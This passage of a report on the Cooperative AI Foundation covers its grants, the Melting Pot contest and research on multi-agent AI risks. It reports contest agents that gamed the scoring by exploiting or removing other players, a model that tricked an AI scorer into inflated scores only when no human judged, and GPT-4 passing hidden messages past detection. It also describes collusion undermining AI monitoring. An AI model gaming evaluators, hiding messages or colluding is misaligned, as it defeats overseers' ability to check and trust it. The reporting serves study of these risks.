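CAIF could also ask for revisions. Of the new projects in 2023, only Stanford's and the joint Washington and Berkeley project were clearly above £200,000, the limit above which projects went to the trustees. The trustees have since lowered the limit to £50,000, according to CAIF's report for 2024. Under that limit, every 2023 project except Khan's would have gone to them.

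CAIF put off fellowships, support for other groups' workshops and small grants for costs such as travel so that it could concentrate on research grants. The fellowships for doctoral students came in autumn 2024. CAIF chose 16 of the 150 applicants as fellows, gave eight of them full funding and spent £278,142 on the programme that year.

In 2024, the first year of the new process, CAIF had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to research. It received just over 350 applications and funded three, for a total of £657,000. Total grant spending was higher, at £1,028,238, partly because it included the fellowships.

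The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024) describes several problems with the program. A large majority of the proposals were outside the field, which CAIF blamed on its own explanation of what it wanted. It had not accepted any proposal without conditions or revisions. The outside committee members had other priorities and changed from round to round, so they could not easily learn from earlier decisions. Detailed feedback took up much of the staff's time, and rejected applicants often read it as encouragement to try again. The acceptance rate was below 1%, mostly because there were too few suitable proposals, and CAIF had more money than it could find good uses for.

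For 2025, CAIF asked for short outlines first and invited full proposals only from the best applicants, who could respond to reviewers before the final decision. It cut the number of rounds from four to two, published a more specific list of topics and moved the final recommendations from outside advisers to its own staff. It also created a track for early-career researchers, with grants of up to £100,000. CAIF expected to save about 40% of the effort in the early stages, but also to wrongly reject a few more good proposals. It argued that exceptional proposals are easy to recognise, but this is hard to check because nobody sees how a rejected project would have turned out.

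The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) reported that its median grant up to then was about £150,000. Universities could add no more than 10% for overheads, far less than many American universities normally charge.

Some later grants directly address the dual-use problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists among its recent awards 639,830 Swedish kronor for Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University to measure AI systems' capacity for coercion, which was its first early-career grant. Another grant, of £74,344, went to Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk to study how models might acquire goals such as spite during training.

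### The 2026 call for up to $10 million

In June 2026 CAIF announced a fund of up to $10 million, more than four times the value of its 2023 grants (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). CAIF's partners in the fund are Google DeepMind, the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google's charitable arm. One project can receive up to $1 million, twice as much as CAIF's largest earlier awards. The announcement does not give each partner's share.

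Many of the 2023 projects studied how a few agents could cooperate better, whereas the new fund supports research on risks from large populations of agents that belong to different people and companies. It covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, ways to monitor and control them, and the systems that agents will rely on for identity, reputation and commitment.

Google DeepMind may have to act on this research's findings about its own products, so it matters who chooses the projects. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, Schmidt Sciences manages the call's operations. Applications closed in August 2026, and decisions were due in the autumn. The foundation had not announced any recipients on its blog by 9 September.

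## Workshops, the Melting Pot contest and early work on multi-agent risk

The first Cooperative AI workshop took place at NeurIPS in December 2020, before the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) existed. According to CAIF's *Events*, researchers in the field organised both that workshop and a second one at NeurIPS, on how to give AI systems incentives to cooperate. CAIF's own events began on a smaller scale, with online seminars in the spring of 2022. Wolfram Barfuss gave the last of these on 19 May. The next seminar CAIF lists is Hammond's June 2025 talk on multi-agent risks.

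CAIF held three in-person events in 2023. In April, it ran a workshop on AI for institutions with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on how the public can help govern new technology. About 25 people from universities and companies attended, and the workshop led to a public website of "project cards", which are proposals for further work. In July, about 30 senior researchers met at a retreat to refine the field's research priorities. A summer school in London taught about 50 early-career researchers. Students paid £249, which included three nights in a hotel, and those without funding could ask CAIF to waive the fee. CAIF later published the lectures as videos.

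### The Melting Pot contest

CAIF's largest event of the year was a contest at NeurIPS 2023, which it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Google DeepMind. It supported the contest with a $134,175 grant to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT. Entrants competed for $10,000 in prizes. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* (2023), the organisers also offered up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants to people from groups with little presence in AI.

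Melting Pot is a collection of game-like worlds for testing how AI agents behave in groups. The contest used four of these worlds, all mixed-motive settings.

| World | Players | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Apples grow only if someone cleans the river, but only eating apples earns a reward |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Berries ripen best when most are the same colour, but players prefer different colours |
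| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players earn rewards by claiming walls, and can permanently remove each other |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Players collect tokens that determine whether they cooperate or defect when they meet |

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Melting Pot Contest* that they wanted to test how well agents cope with new partners rather than new surroundings. Entrants therefore had unlimited access to the four worlds during training, but not to the other players in the final test. They submitted a group of "focal" agents for each world, trained however they liked. Each agent saw a small window of pixels, mostly in front of it, and could communicate only through its visible actions.

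The unfamiliar partners were "background" agents with particular habits. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, some cooperated until another player defected against them once, and defected for the rest of the game. The designers produced these habits by rewarding the agents for certain events in a world and then combining the resulting behaviours with short scripts. One agent in Clean Up cleaned the river only when others were cleaning it.

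In some scenarios, the focal agents were "residents", who outnumbered the background agents. In others, they were "visitors" who joined a group with its own customs. Both tests matter because a habit that is harmless in one agent can do great harm when many share it. In Clean Up, a single player who only eats apples may do very well, but if everyone does the same, the apples stop growing.

Entrants could practise on 22 public scenarios. The final used 51 new ones, with 80 episodes of each, but for ten days beforehand entrants could see their scores on 12 of the 51 and adjust their agents.

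The score was the average reward of the focal agents, adjusted so that 0 matched the worst baseline and 1 the best:

score = (focal agents' average reward − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

The background agents' rewards did not count towards the score. The organisers had chosen scenarios in which agents could do well for themselves while helping the group, and expected high scores to require cooperation.

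The Cooperative AI Foundation counted 672 submissions from 117 teams. Trivedi and colleagues counted 73 teams in the development phase, perhaps because some teams entered without completing an evaluation. Twenty-three teams reached the final, and eight of them beat the best baseline. Their methods included reinforcement learning, imitation of other agents and handwritten rules.

### High scores without cooperation

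The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote separate rules for each world instead of training its agents. In Territory: Rooms, the agents began by turning and firing the beam that claims walls. They treated any neighbour who did not do the same as a background player and attacked it when they could reach it. Another top-six team, rookie, used reinforcement learning but also had its agents colour the middle of the surrounding walls first so that they could recognise each other.

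Trivedi and colleagues saw the effects in videos of the games. In one game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. In a Clean Up scenario, the background agents would start cleaning once a focal agent did. The focal agents lined up to identify their own side, got the others to start cleaning, and then only ate apples.

A hypothetical example shows why the scoring encouraged this. Suppose two focal agents and one background agent can share a territory and earn 10 each. If the focal agents remove the background agent, they earn 14 each.

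| | Focal agents' average | Background agent | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| They remove the third player | 14 | 0 | 28 |

The contest would rank the second result higher, although the group as a whole is worse off. When a single focal agent visited a group, the score was that agent's own reward.

High-scoring teams often left the background agents with low rewards, especially when the teams' agents used hand-written rules. The top two teams also ranked so high because of their results in a few worlds, and did very badly in others. Among eight submissions the organisers analysed in more detail, the winner's had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma, while a low-ranked team's had the highest estimated ability in Allelopathic Harvest.

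In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined more closely what the scores measured. They labelled each scenario with the cooperative skills it required and estimated each submission's skills from how well it did in each one. The top submissions were more likely to earn high scores where the scenario required no cooperative skills, and some lower-scoring submissions were better at cooperating. These estimates rest on only 51 scenarios and on the researchers' own labels, which they say need improvement, but the findings agree with what the organisers saw in the videos.

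The contest therefore gives good evidence that teams could build agents that earned more among strangers than earlier agents had, but poor evidence that those agents were more cooperative. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams separately in each world, used more varied scenarios and measured social welfare in several ways. Scoring agents on the total reward of all players would have penalised the killing in the example above. That measure would not have been enough alone, since the Shaper agent described earlier raised the total reward in one game while leaving its partner worse off.

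A successor contest at NeurIPS 2024 used language-model agents in text-based worlds that resemble tabletop role-playing games. It attracted 197 participants and 878 submissions, according to Tilli's *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025). Entrants again had to prepare for unseen scenarios and unfamiliar partners (*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 2025).

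### The turn to multi-agent risk

The winning agents had cooperated well with each other, at the expense of everyone else. Hammond had discussed a similar danger a few months earlier in a talk at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports the development of new technologies. The talk, summarised in *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023), was about "delegation games", where people hand tasks to AI systems that then interact. Hammond separated control from cooperation, much as the 2020 paper had separated its "vertical" and "horizontal" problems.

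Hammond suggested using measures such as the price of anarchy to assess how well agents cooperate. The price of anarchy is the best total result the players could achieve divided by their total in the worst equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two cooperating players get 6 between them and two defecting players get 2, so the price of anarchy is 3.

The talk also covered collusion between AI systems, and a working group at the same workshop proposed a project to prevent it. The group wanted to classify the ways agents can collude and run simulations to find out which conditions, such as private communication channels or identities that persist between interactions, make collusion more likely. Possible remedies included giving agents more varied goals, replacing them regularly and adding other agents to supervise them. The group recognised that these measures might also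 block useful cooperation or create new tools for surveillance.

CAIF then advised on preparations for the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted in November 2023. The trustees do not describe the advice, but they report that CAIF built good connections with the new AI Safety Institutes in Britain and the United States. That year CAIF also talked to the British government's AI safety task force about multi-agent risks, which are harms that arise when several AI systems interact and that testing each system alone may not reveal. It also ran a hackathon on these risks with the research group Apart Research.

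This work grew into a long report that the trustees planned to launch in 2024. It came out in February 2025 with 44 authors, including Hadfield, who was then a trustee, and several researchers CAIF had funded.

### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

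Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In an experiment for the report, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to move right for an ambulance, as American rules require, and another to move left, as Indian rules require. The two models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. This result is hardly surprising, since the models were trained on opposite rules. The experiment illustrates the problem well but does not show how often it would occur on real roads.

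Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting where the agents could have made at least one of them better off without making another worse off. This includes overfishing as well as wars and lawsuits. Their example is GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of language-model agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

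Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. In 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusted prices automatically, and profit margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. The case is more worrying than the laboratory examples because real customers paid the higher prices, and algorithms can learn to collude without being instructed to.

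The report also describes seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of these failures and often overlap.

| Risk factor | How it can lead to harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents cannot verify what others know, so they miss good deals or deceive each other |
| Network effects | Errors spread as agents pass information on |
| Selection pressures | Competition or training favours aggressive or deceptive agents |
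| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a feedback loop, as in the 2010 "flash crash" on financial markets |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or they use credible threats for extortion |
| Emergent agency | A group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents together, or one compromised agent affects others |

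### Whether aligning each system would be enough

Most AI safety research deals with a single system. If every system were aligned with its own user, there might seem to be little left to fix. People do not want blocked ambulances or empty fisheries, so agents that serve them faithfully should try to avoid both, and very capable agents should also be good at negotiating.

Hammond and colleagues reply that capable, aligned agents can still produce disastrous outcomes together, even when their goals are very similar. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example, since each agent serves its own user best by defecting. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating. But they think conflict and collusion could get worse with more capable systems, because these problems result from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of skill.

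The disagreement depends partly on what "aligned" means. Hammond and colleagues use the word narrowly, for a system that serves its own principal, while other writers use it for a system that does what is good in general. Alignment in the broader sense would prevent much of the conflict, because such an agent would have little reason to extort money or overfish. It would not prevent all miscoordination, since two well-meaning drivers can still follow different rules. Customers might also prefer an agent that puts them first.

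Testing systems one at a time can also miss risks, because several models that each seem safe can carry out a cyberattack together if someone divides it into harmless-looking steps. In another experiment for the report, researchers trained a small language model on documents that described how to manipulate other models, then asked it to write film reviews for a score of up to 10. When told that another AI system would do the scoring, the model tricked the scorer into awarding 1,000 points in about 4% of its attempts. It never tried this when told that a person would score the reviews, so a test with only human judges would have missed the behaviour.

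Collusion could also weaken safety methods that use one AI system to check another. In one study that Hammond and colleagues describe, the language model GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26% of the time, although nobody had trained it to do so. Some researchers think developers can easily prevent collusion by restricting how systems communicate or by training them differently, but Hammond and colleagues answer that very few studies have tested this. They also accept that cooperative AI can do much less when users themselves are determined to harm each other.

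Most of this evidence comes from small experiments with models that are now old, and the report acknowledged that most of the risks had not yet appeared in practice. It makes a convincing case for testing agents together, but does not establish how likely serious harm is. Research on collusion has continued. *Colosseum* (2026), which cites the report, covers auditing for collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate. It also cites a 2026 paper by Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid on applying human safeguards against collusion to AI systems.

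### How CAIF judged its success

In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation measured its success mainly by whether it had completed its planned activities. It listed ten for the year and marked seven as complete, two as in progress and one, the fellowship programme, as on hold. It also surveyed event attendees and held review meetings after events. The trustees considered this approach appropriate for a new organisation in a young field.

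This is a reasonable way to check whether a small charity can carry out its plans, but it is little help in judging the value of the work. For example, the Melting Pot contest counted as complete whether or not its scores measured cooperation. In late 2023 CAIF began to set out how it expected its activities to lead to results, so that it could measure outcomes from 2024.

CAIF's 2025 Impact Report covers its work from its founding to the end of 2024. Tilli warns that this kind of work usually takes years to have measurable effects, and that many CAIF-funded projects were still under way. The report therefore focuses on what CAIF did and why it expected its work to help.

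The early signs of success that Tilli mentions come partly from surveys. For example, 74% of attendees at the 2024 summer school said it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. This is encouraging, but people who choose to attend such a course are already interested in the subject, and they may not act on their enthusiasm. A better test would be whether attendees are more likely to be working in the field several years later than similar applicants who did not get a place.
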